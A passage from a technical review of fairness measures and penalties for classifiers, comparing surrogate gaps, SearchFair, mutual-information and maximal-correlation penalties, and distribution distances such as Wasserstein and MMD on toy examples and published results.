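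| Linear | 0.060, 81.0% | 0.037, 89.2% | 0.039, 63.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052, 80.8% | 0.043, 89.4% | 0.039, 62.9% |
| Hinge | 0.051, 80.8% | 0.035, 89.1% | 0.033, 62.5% |
| Sigmoid | 0.033, 80.2% | 0.021, 88.9% | 0.034, 62.9% |
| Scaled sigmoid | 0.029, 80.5% | 0.014, 88.9% | 0.030, 62.7% |

Every penalty removed most of the gap, and on Adult the bounded curves clearly did best. The evidence from the other two datasets is weaker. The COMPAS gaps differ by less than 0.01, while their standard deviations are around 0.02. On Bank Marketing, the scaled sigmoid's standard deviation of 0.031 is twice its average gap. The scaled sigmoid also had an advantage, because Yao and colleagues chose its w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 by fairness on a validation set, and w = 1 gives the plain sigmoid.

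They also tried to remove the error directly. Their "balanced surrogate" multiplies the curve for one group by a factor, which they repeatedly reset during training to make the surrogate gap equal the true one. This helped the unbounded curves a little, for example reducing the linear curve's gap on Adult from 0.060 to 0.053. It sometimes hurt the bounded ones, raising the scaled sigmoid's gap on Adult from 0.029 to 0.037.

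The balanced surrogate adds nothing as a measure, because computing its factor for group B requires knowing the true gap. Each classifier would also need its own formula. With the plain sigmoid, the factor would have to be 0.14 for classifier P and 1.26 for classifier Q.

### When a small surrogate gap guarantees a small true gap

A bounded curve does allow a guarantee if nobody's value is close to the middle. Suppose φ is at least 1 − γ for every accepted person and at most γ for every rejected one, with γ below ½. Let a and b be the true acceptance rates in A and B, and suppose a is the larger. The average of φ in A is at least a(1 − γ), because rejected people contribute at least zero. The average in B is at most b + (1 − b)γ. Subtracting,

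$$G_\phi \;\ge\; a(1-\gamma) - b - (1-b)\gamma \;=\; (a-b)(1-\gamma) - \gamma.$$

If the surrogate gap is at most ε, it follows that

$$\text{true gap} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

No smaller bound holds in general. Let φ be 0.6 for everyone in A and 0.4 for everyone in B. The classifier accepts all of A and none of B, so the true gap is 1, but the surrogate gap is 0.2. Here γ = 0.4, and the bound is 0.6/0.6 = 1, which equals the true gap.

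The published bounds are too small for this example. Khatti and colleagues give ε + γ, which is 0.6 here. They derived it from a theorem of Yao and colleagues, whose bound is ε/2 + γ, or 0.5. Yao and colleagues' proof assumes a curve that passes through the origin, then substitutes the sigmoid, which equals ½ at zero. Khatti and colleagues correct for this by working with 2φ − 1, but they place its values for accepted people between 1 − γ and 1, when the range is 1 − 2γ to 1. Correcting that step gives ε + 2γ, which is valid and slightly looser than the bound above whenever either is informative. The error matters little for a very steep curve. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, Khatti and colleagues' bound is 0.060 and the bound above is 0.061.

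For P and Q under the plain sigmoid, γ is 0.27 and the bounds are 0.53 and 0.55. P's bound is close to its true gap of 0.5, but Q's is almost uninformative because its true gap is zero. To reach γ = 0.01 with the plain sigmoid, every score would have to be at least 4.6 away from zero. With w = 50, a distance of 0.09 is enough. A few scores can be closer to zero, since each adds at most 1/n to the bound, where n is the size of that person's group. In a small group, even a few such scores can make the bound too loose to be useful.

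### Convex bounds on both sides

The bounded curves are not convex, so training may settle on a poor solution. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, tried to keep the problem convex and still guarantee a limit on the true gap. They first rewrite the gap as the acceptance rate in A plus the rejection rate in B, minus 1. They then replace the decisions with a convex curve κ to limit the gap from above and with a concave curve δ to limit it from below. One of their pairs is

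$$\kappa(t)=\max(0,\,t+1), \qquad \delta(t)=\min(t,\,1).$$

The upper measure U is the mean of κ(f) in A plus the mean of κ(−f) in B, minus 1. The lower measure L is the same with δ in place of κ. For P, L = −1 and U = 2. For Q, L = −1 and U = 3. Neither range narrows down the acceptance gap, which always lies between −1 and 1.

The two measures also cannot both be small. At every score, κ exceeds δ by at least 1, so U exceeds L by at least 2. No model can satisfy both U ≤ 0.05 and L ≥ −0.05 on any dataset.

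Zhang and colleagues knew that limiting U and L to the desired gap guarantees nothing, and derived corrected limits. These depend on R, the largest gap that any classifier could produce from the available features. For the pair above, their result simplifies to

$$L + (1-R) \;\le\; \text{true gap} \;\le\; U - (1-R).$$

Since U − L is at least 2, this range is at least 2R wide. Every classifier has a gap between −R and R, also a width of 2R. If a developer sets the same limit in both directions, the problem therefore has a solution only when the limit is at least R, and then every classifier meets it. Zhang and colleagues give R as 0.967 for Adult and 0.516 for the Dutch census data, so the problem has no solution on either dataset with a limit of 0.05.

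Lohaus and colleagues found the same failure on a small synthetic dataset, computing the worst cases over linear classifiers only. The problem had no solution when the limit in both directions was 1.13 or less, although no gap can exceed 1. When the limit in one direction was zero, it had no solution if the other limit was 1.95 or less.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reached much smaller gaps on Adult and Dutch than the covariance and convex-concave constraints did. One reason may be that their second corrected constraint, as printed, adds a constant that their bound requires them to subtract. With the constant added, the problem can have solutions at small limits, but the guarantee no longer holds. If R is below the limit, no classifier needs a fairness constraint. In a version of Adult with sex shuffled at random, R was 0.046, and none of four standard classifiers had a gap above 0.001.

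### SearchFair

A surrogate that measures the gap poorly may still move a model toward a smaller gap. The SearchFair method of Lohaus and colleagues uses the surrogate only for this purpose and checks progress with the true gap.

1. Train with λ = 0 and compute the true acceptance gap on the training data. Its sign shows which group the model favours.
2. Choose a convex penalty that pushes against that group. Lohaus and colleagues use U if the model favours A and −L if it favours B. They take no absolute value, so a large enough λ pushes the model past equality.
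3. Train with λ = 1 and check that the sign of the true gap has changed. If it has not, try another range for λ or another penalty.
4. Train with λ halfway between the two values and compute the true gap again. Keep the half of the interval whose ends have gaps of opposite sign. Repeat until there have been ten such steps.
5. Of the two models at the ends of the final interval, return the one with the smaller true gap.

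The search works because the gap changes continuously with λ, so it must pass through zero between a positive value and a negative one. Lohaus and colleagues prove this continuity for the gap in the whole population if the training objective is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, so a small change in λ moves the solution only slightly) and almost nobody scores exactly zero. On a finite dataset the gap moves in small jumps, so the search ends near zero but not exactly at it.

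They compared SearchFair with other methods on six datasets. Four are described above. The other two are Communities and Crime, where the task is to predict which US communities have high rates of violent crime, and German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants. The results below are for flexible models on test data. The last column shows the error rate of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer and so has a gap of zero.

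| Dataset | Gap, no constraint | Gap, zero covariance | Gap, SearchFair | Error, no constraint | Error, SearchFair | Error, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 15% | 17% | 48% |
| Adult | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Dutch | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 19% | 23% | 48% |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 32% | 40% | 46% |
| Communities and Crime | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 14% | 32% | 34% |
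| German Credit | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 25% | 25% | 29% |

SearchFair had a much smaller gap than the covariance constraint on five of the six datasets, and a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues did about as well. The smaller gap came with a loss in accuracy of 2 percentage points on CelebA and 4 on Dutch. But on Adult and on Communities and Crime, SearchFair was barely more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. This is a weakness of the acceptance gap as a target, since a classifier that rejects everyone meets demographic parity perfectly. The German Credit result is weak evidence either way, because the gap was small from the start and the test set had only 300 people.

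### Hard constraints on steep curves

Khatti and colleagues instead make the curve steep enough to measure the gap well, and they impose a hard constraint on the gap using a solver designed for constrained problems. Their constraint follows the four-fifths rule, so the average of φ in each group must be at least a fraction r of the average in the other.

With the plain sigmoid, the ratio of true acceptance rates fell far short of the required ratio. To take an extreme example, if everyone in A scores 0.1 and everyone in B scores −0.1, the sigmoid averages 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B. The ratio of these averages is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, although the classifier accepts all of A and none of B. When Khatti and colleagues multiplied the scores by 50 before applying the sigmoid or the smoothed step, the actual ratios closely matched the required ones.

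At r = 0.8, the models were 90.1% accurate on the law-student data and 81.4% accurate on Adult. At r = 0.9, they were 89.9% and 80.8% accurate. Giving everyone the same answer is 89.1% accurate on the law-student data and 75.6% accurate on Adult, so the Adult result is more impressive. Adding a second fairness constraint on Adult at r = 0.8 reduced accuracy to 75.7%, barely better than rejecting everyone. These results are on training data, though Khatti and colleagues report similar ones on test data.

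Despite the warnings about weak gradients, they did not find that steep curves made training harder. This may be partly because their solver treats the constraint separately from the prediction loss. The method was slow on Adult, where an average run took 380 minutes with the smoothed step, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with a covariance constraint.

A steeper curve moves the loophole closer to the threshold without closing it. At w = 50, scores of 0.1 and −0.1 no longer pass the four-fifths test, but scores of 0.001 and −0.001 do, with a ratio of 0.95.

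Even the exact gap has a related problem, because it counts a score of 0.001 as a full acceptance. Suppose training must bring P's gap to zero, and every change to the scores increases the prediction loss. The smallest increase may come from lowering one of A's scores from 1 to −0.001 and raising one of B's from −1 to 0.001. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 1/2. But if everyone's score shifts by 0.002 in either direction, as could easily happen after retraining on slightly different data, a gap of 1/4 returns. A constraint on the exact gap, or on a curve steep enough to imitate it, can therefore push people's scores close to the threshold, where decisions are least likely to hold for new cases.

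Lohaus and colleagues did not test for crowding, but some of their results show that fairness on the training data can fail to carry over to new data. With equal opportunity as the target and 1,500 training communities from Communities and Crime, SearchFair's flexible models had an average gap of 0.30 on test data. The covariance constraint did equally well, and the method of Cotter and colleagues had a gap of 0.34.

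## How much a prediction reveals about the group

Every surrogate gap compares an average in group A with an average in group B. Another family of penalties defines demographic parity as statistical independence between the decision and the group, so knowing one doesn't help anyone guess the other. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) defines it this way. This definition also covers attributes with many values, such as age, and allows any measure of statistical dependence to serve as a penalty.

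### Mutual information and the prejudice index

The mutual information of two quantities is the average reduction in uncertainty about one of them from learning the other. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For a decision Y and a group S,

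$$I(Y;S)=\sum_{y,s} p(y,s)\,\ln\frac{p(y,s)}{p(y)\,p(s)}.$$

If Y and S are independent, then p(y,s) = p(y)p(s), so every logarithm is zero. In P, half of all people are in A and half are accepted, so independence would put a quarter of people in each combination of decision and group. The actual shares are 3/8 for accepted members of A, 3/8 for rejected members of B, and 1/8 for each of the other two combinations. The sum is 0.131 nats for P and zero for Q.

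Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, called this quantity the prejudice index. They also gave a normalised form,

$$\text{NPI}=\frac{I(Y;S)}{\sqrt{H(Y)\,H(S)}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. It is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of the uncertainty about the decision that the group removes, and the share of the uncertainty about the group that the decision removes. For P both shares are 0.131/0.693, so the normalised index is 0.189.

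Their penalty, the prejudice remover, uses the model's probabilities instead of its decisions so that the index changes smoothly during training. A group's chance of acceptance is then the average probability of acceptance that the model gives its members.

### The 2012 experiment

Kamishima and colleagues tested the penalty on 16,281 records from Adult, with sex as the group. They compared it with the best of three methods that Calders and Verwer tested on the same dataset in a 2010 paper. That method uses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class. It fits one classifier for men and one for women, then adjusts the number of favourable outcomes in each group until the acceptance gap is close to zero.

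| Method | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 85.0% | 0.184 | 0.049 |
| Prejudice remover, weight 5 | 84.2% | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| Prejudice remover, weight 15 | 80.1% | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Prejudice remover, weight 30 | 76.9% | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Naive Bayes without sex | 82.6% | 0.267 | 0.072 |
| Calders and Verwer's method | 81.3% | −0.002 | 0.000004 |

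The prejudice remover penalty reduced unfairness, but Calders and Verwer's method removed nearly all of it and kept more accuracy. At a weight of 30, the penalty cut the acceptance gap by 95% but the normalised index by only 66%. These figures are consistent with a model that accepts about 1% of men and almost no women, which is barely more accurate than rejecting everyone.

The gap and the index diverge here because the same gap gives higher mutual information when nearly everyone receives the same answer. With groups of equal size, acceptance rates of 52.5% and 47.5% give 0.0013 nats, while rates of 10% and 5% give 0.0046. Rates of 95% and 90% also give 0.0046, because swapping acceptance and rejection doesn't change mutual information. The two employers from the first section, whose ratios of acceptance rates were 50% and about 95%, therefore have the same mutual information as well as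 the same gap.

Kamishima and colleagues argued that their method had a different advantage, since it could favour features unrelated to the group instead of raising every score in the disadvantaged group by the same amount. They tested this on synthetic data with two features. The first was random noise, and the second was the same noise plus 1 for one group and minus 1 for the other. Without the penalty, the model gave both features a weight of about 11. With a large penalty, the weights for one group were 55.3 and −53.0. They interpreted this as a move towards ignoring the second feature, but the model used that feature heavily. The two weights nearly cancel, and a separate constant for each group cancels the shift, which leaves a small multiple of the noise. The resulting scores are almost independent of the group because the model uses group membership to correct them.

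### The model's probabilities and its actual decisions

If the model's probability of acceptance is the sigmoid of each score, the index that the prejudice remover minimises ranks P and Q in the wrong order.

| Prejudice index, in nats | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| From sigmoid probabilities | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| From decisions | 0.131 | 0 |

The index depends on the same average sigmoid values as the surrogate gap in the previous section, so it inherits the sigmoid's error.

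Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, identified this as the reason their penalty had performed worse than Calders and Verwer's method. They call independence under the model's probabilities "model-based" and independence of the final decisions "actual". The two would coincide if a classifier drew each decision at random with the probability it predicted, but classifiers normally accept everyone above one half and reject everyone below it. Some models also estimate how features are distributed, and errors in that estimate are a further problem.

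One of their small examples shows how much the two conditions can differ. It has two groups and one yes-or-no feature, and 40% of each group deserve acceptance. In the first group, the model gives people with the feature a probability of 0.625 and people without it 0.294. In the second group, the probabilities are 0.471 and 0.364. The average is 0.4 in both groups, so model-based independence holds exactly. But the classifier accepts the 32% of the first group who have the feature and nobody in the second group.

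They then changed the prejudice remover to compute mutual information from decisions. This penalty has no useful gradient, for the reasons given in the first section, so they minimised it with Powell's method, which doesn't need gradients. Both versions used logistic regression.

| Data and penalty | Accuracy | Share accepted | Acceptance gap | Normalised index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 86.2% | 18.5% | 0.172 | 0.045 |
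| Adult, on probabilities | 81.4% | 5.0% | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Adult, on decisions | 82.8% | 24.1% | 0.008 | 0.00007 |
| Dutch, none | 81.9% | 42.2% | 0.171 | 0.022 |
| Dutch, on probabilities | 79.0% | 32.0% | 0.161 | 0.023 |
| Dutch, on decisions | 71.6% | 63.5% | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

Penalising decisions nearly eliminated the gap on both datasets, but greatly reduced accuracy on the Dutch dataset. Penalising probabilities, as in the original version, barely helped on the Dutch dataset, where the index of the actual decisions rose slightly. The penalty weights differed greatly (30 for probabilities and 10,000 for decisions), but a larger weight would not have helped the original version, because above 100 it gave everyone the same answer.

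The Adult results also show that the choice of measure can determine whether a penalty appears to reduce unfairness. About a third of the records are for women, which implies that the unpenalised model accepted roughly 24% of men and 7% of women, and the model with the penalty on probabilities accepted roughly 7% and 1%. The acceptance gap fell by two-thirds and the normalised index by 43%, but the ratio that the four-fifths rule uses got worse, falling from 0.29 to 0.18.

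A simpler method did better than both penalties. Kamishima and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression for each group and added a constant to each group's scores, chosen so that the groups' actual acceptance rates matched. The gap fell below 0.002 on both datasets, and accuracy was 84.0% on Adult and 77.8% on Dutch.

### Maximal correlation and Rényi-type penalties

Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships, which is why the correlation between score and group is zero in P. Maximal correlation, also called Rényi or HGR correlation, allows any transformation of each quantity first and takes the highest correlation that results:

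$$\rho_{\max}(Y,S)=\sup_{f,\,g}\ \text{corr}\big(f(Y),\,g(S)\big).$$

The maximal correlation between Y and S is zero only if they are independent, and one if they are strictly dependent. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019) use its square as a penalty in *Rényi Fair Inference*. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) also treats it as a measure of unfairness, with a higher value meaning a more unfair model.

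Trying every transformation sounds impossible, but when both quantities take only a few values there is a shortcut. Make a matrix with a row for each decision and a column for each group, and fill it with the values $p(y,s)/\sqrt{p(y)\,p(s)}$. The maximal correlation is the matrix's second-largest singular value, a standard quantity in linear algebra. For the decisions in P, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

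with singular values 1 and 0.5. The first is always 1, so the maximal correlation is 0.5. For Q it is 0. During training, Baharlouei and colleagues fill the matrix with the model's probabilities. This repeats the error of the prejudice remover, giving 0.12 for P and 0.13 for Q.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use a related penalty called exponential Rényi mutual information, or ERMI:

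$$\text{ERMI}=\sum_{y,s}\frac{p(y,s)^2}{p(y)\,p(s)}-1.$$

Statisticians know this as a chi-squared divergence. It is 0.25 for the decisions in P and 0 for those in Q. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it equals the square of the maximal correlation and simplifies to

$$\text{ERMI}=\frac{p_A\,p_B}{a(1-a)}\,(\text{acceptance gap})^2,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the population and $a$ is the overall acceptance rate. So in the simplest setting, these measures are rescaled versions of the acceptance gap. They become more useful when there are several groups or outcomes, or when the attribute is continuous.

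The original prejudice remover could not directly handle a continuous attribute such as age. A developer could cut age into bands, but the measure would then miss differences within a band. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, avoid this with a penalty that is never smaller than the maximal correlation and can be estimated from small batches of data. They suggest that financial status and mixed ethnicity need such a penalty.

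The main theoretical argument for ERMI is that a small value guarantees small values of several other measures. Lowy and colleagues prove that mutual information never exceeds ERMI (for P, the values are 0.131 and 0.25). They also state that maximal correlation never exceeds ERMI, but P is a counterexample, with a maximal correlation of 0.5. It is the square of the maximal correlation that never exceeds ERMI, so an ERMI of 0.01 guarantees a maximal correlation of at most 0.1, not 0.01. This error doesn't affect their training method.

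The guarantee is weak for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, and a classifier accepts 0.5% of this group and 50.5% of everyone else. The acceptance gap is 50 percentage points, but ERMI is only about 0.01.

ERMI is also better suited to training in small batches. Small batches tend to exaggerate unfairness, which biases the gradient estimates for many penalties. Lowy and colleagues rewrite ERMI as the maximum, over an auxiliary matrix, of an average with one term for each person, so a batch of any size gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. On Adult, batches of four people worked almost as well as the full dataset. With one person per batch, the competing methods did no better than randomly replacing some of the model's answers with the most common one. Lowy and colleagues judged fairness in these tests by the largest difference between a group's acceptance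 rate and the overall rate, because that measure is more widely used than ERMI.

### Objections to maximal correlation as a measure

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, make three criticisms of maximal correlation. The most serious is that it can be meaningless on a finite dataset. If everyone has a different value of the attribute, some transformation turns each person's value into their prediction, so the maximal correlation is 1 even when the attribute and the prediction are unrelated. Similarly, no raw score in P occurs in both groups, so the maximal correlation between score and group is 1. The same would happen with almost any classifier whose scores have many decimal places.

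Software avoids this by restricting the transformations, for example to those a particular neural network can learn. The result then depends on that network's design and training, so two teams can get different values for the same model.

Their second criticism is that maximal correlation also measures kinds of dependence that may not be unfair. Suppose predicted salaries have the same average at every age but vary more among older people. Maximal correlation is then above zero, although the wider spread may have an innocent explanation. The third criticism is that maximal correlation does not depend on scale. If a company shrinks all differences in predicted salary to a tenth of their size, the maximal correlation between predicted salary and age stays the same. Neither criticism matters much for a yes-or-no decision and two groups, where maximal correlation depends only on the acceptance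 rates and group sizes.

Giuliani and colleagues propose an alternative that measures how steeply the prediction changes with a chosen function of the attribute. In its simplest form it is

$$\left|\frac{\text{Cov}(x,y)}{\text{Var}(x)}\right|,$$

the slope of the best straight line through the data, with x for the attribute and y for the prediction. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, this is exactly the absolute acceptance gap. A straight line misses a pattern that favours the young and the old over the middle-aged, so users can add higher powers of x, but they have to choose how many.

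Their measure is also vulnerable to overfitting. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on the Communities and Crime dataset, using the percentage of Black residents raised to powers up to the fifth. The target was 20% of the simple slope in the original data. The constrained models reached 24% on the training data but averaged between 64% and 69% on new data.

### A second model that guesses the group

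Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, use adversarial training, the alternative that Beutel and colleagues compared with their correlation penalty. A second model, the adversary, learns to predict a person's group from the first model's output. The first model learns to predict well while making the adversary fail. The adversary's success serves as the penalty, and one can read it as a measure of unfairness.

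The measures above use the same idea, because each is how well an ideal guesser can do under a particular scoring rule.

- If we count correct guesses and the groups are equal in size, the best success rate is one half plus half the absolute acceptance gap.
- If the guesser states probabilities and pays a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct group, its average saving over guessing blindly is the mutual information.
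- If we score it by squared error, the share of the error that it eliminates is the square of the maximal correlation, as Baharlouei and colleagues prove for two groups.

For the decisions in P, the best way to guess a person's group is to guess A if they were accepted and B if they were rejected. This is right 75% of the time. Knowing the decision reduces the lowest achievable log loss by 0.131 nats and the lowest achievable squared error by 25%. For the decisions in Q, the best guess is no better than chance.

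The results change if the guesser sees the raw scores.

| What the best guesser sees | Correct, P | Correct, Q | Nats saved, P | Nats saved, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 75% | 50% | 0.131 | 0 |
| Raw scores | 100% | 75% | 0.693 | 0.347 |

In Q, everyone who scores 5 is in A and everyone who scores 1 is in B. Only the people who score −1 can't be told apart by group. An adversary given the scores therefore penalises Q for differences that don't affect any decision. Kernel and transport distances, which compare the groups' whole score distributions, are also sensitive to these differences.

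The result also depends on how flexible the guesser is. A logistic regression given the raw scores in P saves nothing, because their covariance with the group is zero. On Q it saves 0.089 nats. Q is therefore more unfair than P when measured with this guesser, but P is more unfair when measured with the best possible guesser, whether that guesser is given scores or decisions.

A guesser may fail because it is too weak or badly trained, so its success rate on a large set of new people is only a lower bound on how much the output reveals. On the people it was trained on, its success rate can be misleadingly high. If everyone's score is different, a very flexible guesser can memorise which score belongs to which group and reach 100% on any classifier. Giuliani and colleagues found this flaw in maximal correlation.

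### Interpreting the values

There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable number of nats. Kamishima and colleagues write in the 2017 paper that decisions count as unfair when an index is worse than a "pre-specified level", but they don't propose a level. The four-fifths rule, an existing legal standard, doesn't correspond to a single threshold either. With groups of equal size, acceptance rates of 50% and 40% just meet the rule and give a mutual information of 0.0051 nats. Rates of 10% and 8% also just meet it, but give 0.0006 nats. A limit that matched the rule for the first pair of rates would be about eight times too lenient for the second.

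The largest possible value also depends on group size, because a decision cannot remove more uncertainty about group membership than there was to begin with. The limit is 0.693 nats for two equal groups but 0.056 nats when one of the two makes up 1% of the population. Normalising only partly corrects for this. If a classifier accepts half of the majority and nobody from a 1% minority, the normalised index is still only about 0.035.

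None of these measures shows which group is worse off. If A and B swapped acceptance rates in P, the acceptance gap would change from 1/2 to −1/2, but the prejudice index, the maximal correlation and the best guesser's success rate would stay the same. A developer has to look at the acceptance rates to find out which group a model disadvantages.

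## Comparing the two groups' scores as distributions and pair by pair

Two groups can have the same mean score, and even the same variance, and still have very different acceptance rates, as in classifier P. One response is to compare the groups' whole score distributions. If the distributions are identical, the groups' acceptance rates are equal at every threshold. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) call this condition strong demographic parity in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. A penalty for violating it needs a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. Several distances do this, but which of two imperfect classifiers is further from parity can depend on the distance used.

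### The largest difference in expected value

Most of these distances have the same form. Choose a class Ψ of functions of the score, compare each function's average in the two groups, and take the largest difference:

$$D_\Psi = \sup_{\psi \in \Psi} \big|\,\text{mean of } \psi(f(x)) \text{ in A} \;-\; \text{mean of } \psi(f(x)) \text{ in B}\,\big|.$$

Statisticians call this an integral probability metric, and Rychener and colleagues use it as a general definition of unfairness. The absolute surrogate gap is the special case in which the class contains only one curve.

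| Measure | Functions in the class | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance gap | The step at zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference in mean scores | ψ(t) = t | 0 | 2 |
| Kolmogorov distance | A step at any threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein distance | Any function with a slope between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| L² distance | Any function whose squared slope integrates to at most 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Total variation | Any function with values between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

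The Kolmogorov distance is the largest acceptance gap at any threshold. In P the largest gap occurs at thresholds between −1 and 1. In Q the gap is zero at those thresholds but 1/2 at any threshold from 1 up to 5, where the classifier would accept half of A and nobody in B.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move A's scores to turn them into B's. With equal numbers in each group, we can find it by sorting both lists and pairing the scores in order. In P this pairs −3 with −1 and the three 1s with −1, −1 and 3, so every score moves by 2. In Q the two 5s each move by 4 and the two −1s stay where they are, so the average is again 2. Once we know the pairing, the distance is an average of differences between scores, so it has a gradient that gradient descent can use.

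The L² distance squares the gap at each threshold, adds up the squares over all thresholds and takes the square root. Total variation counts any difference between the distributions, so it is 1 for P, where no score occurs in both groups. When the groups are the same size, the best guesser in the previous section is right with probability one half plus half the total variation.

### Fairness at other thresholds

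P and Q tie on both the Kolmogorov and the Wasserstein distance, although only P has an acceptance gap at the threshold of zero. This is a serious fault in the distances if the threshold will stay there, but they give a useful warning about Q if it may change. With Q, a bank that raised the threshold to 2 would accept half of A and nobody in B.

The second case is common in credit. *findr* (2026) penalises the Wasserstein distance between groups' credit scores so that lenders rely less on corrections specific to one threshold. *AdapFair* (2024) notes that a threshold giving parity on one dataset may not do so on another. For equal opportunity, the Wasserstein penalty compares only the members of each group whose true label is positive.

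Jiang and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the average absolute acceptance gap over thresholds drawn uniformly from that range. They show that it also equals the expected share of one group's decisions that would change if we moved its scores onto the other group's. *RECAST* (2026) reports this distance as a measure called "threshold-invariant demographic parity disparity".

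However, the average over all thresholds includes some that nobody would use. At every threshold from −1 up to 1, P has a gap of 1/2 and Q has no gap. A bank that always kept its threshold in this range would have no reason to prefer P to Q or to treat them as equal.

The average also depends on the scale of the scores. Converting the scores to probabilities with a sigmoid changes no decisions, but the Wasserstein distance becomes 0.34 for P and 0.13 for Q. Averaging uniformly over probability thresholds weights the raw scores unevenly, because the sigmoid compresses the range from 1 to 5 into the range from 0.73 to 0.99. The Kolmogorov distance depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.5 for both classifiers.

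A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small acceptance gap either. If everyone in A scores 0.001 and everyone in B scores −0.001, the distance is 0.002 and the gap is 1. *findr* acknowledges that its penalty does not guarantee a particular level of fairness at every threshold. A small Kolmogorov distance does guarantee a small acceptance gap, because it is the largest gap at any threshold, including zero. But it is built from step functions, so it is no more useful for gradient descent than the acceptance gap itself.

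### Functions as utilities

Rychener and colleagues interpret the whole family in terms of welfare. They treat each function in the class as a possible utility function, which describes how much a person values each prediction. Someone judging a classifier before birth, without knowing their group, features or preferences, could call it fair to within ε if the two groups' expected utilities differ by at most ε for every utility function in the class. The distance is the smallest ε for which this holds.

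Rychener and colleagues conclude that there is no objective reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance to the others, and choose between them on computational grounds. But their interpretation suggests choosing according to how the predictions affect people. If a score determines only whether someone gets a loan, the relevant utility function is a step at zero, and the measure is again the acceptance gap. If a prediction sets a salary, as in their example, its size matters to the person who receives it, and a wider class of utility functions makes sense.

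Some of these classes contain utility functions that hardly anyone has. The function that produces P's Wasserstein distance of 2 takes the values 2, 0, 2 and 0 at scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Someone with this utility would prefer a score of −3 to −1 and a score of 1 to 3. If we allow only functions that never fall as the score rises, the largest difference drops to 1 for P and stays at 2 for Q, so the two classifiers tie only if we include people who sometimes prefer a lower score.

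A distance of zero also doesn't mean that a model treats both groups well. Rychener and colleagues describe an employer who predicts applicants' skill, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in each of two age groups. Junior applicants' skill equals their college grade, while senior applicants' skill equals their work experience, which the employer cannot observe. The most accurate model predicts each junior's skill perfectly and gives every senior 1/2. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions is then 1/4, although their means are equal.

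The most accurate model that gives both groups the same distribution of scores predicts from college grades in both groups. Every distance between the distributions falls to zero, but a senior applicant's salary now depends on a grade unrelated to their skill. Rychener and colleagues compare this to a lottery. If the age groups are equal in size, the mean squared error rises by half.

### Kernels and bandwidth

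A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two values. The Gaussian kernel,

$$K(s,t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a class of functions built from a kernel. Its square has a simple formula:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean similarity within A} + \text{mean similarity within B} - 2 \times \text{mean similarity between A and B}.$$

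If the groups have the same distribution, two people from different groups are on average as similar as two people from the same group, and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the population value is zero only in that case. But the bandwidth can affect which of two imperfect classifiers has the higher value.

| Bandwidth | Squared MMD, P | Squared MMD, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.500 |
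| 2 | 0.213 | 0.432 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.137 |

P is about twice as unfair as Q at a bandwidth of 1, but about half as unfair at a bandwidth of 2. A very wide kernel picks up little except the difference in mean scores, which is zero in P.

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the bandwidth, so changing the units can also reverse the order. A common rule avoids this by setting the bandwidth to the median distance between pairs of scores. The median is 2 for both P and Q, so the rule makes the fair classifier look worse. *AdapFair* cites this dependence on the kernel as a reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance.

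The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, applies the same idea to statistical dependence. It is the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of score and group and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. Its advantage is that the attribute can be continuous, or several attributes at once. For two groups coded as 1 and 0, with the product of the codes as the kernel for the group,

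$$\text{HSIC} = (p_A\,p_B)^2 \times \text{MMD}^2,$$

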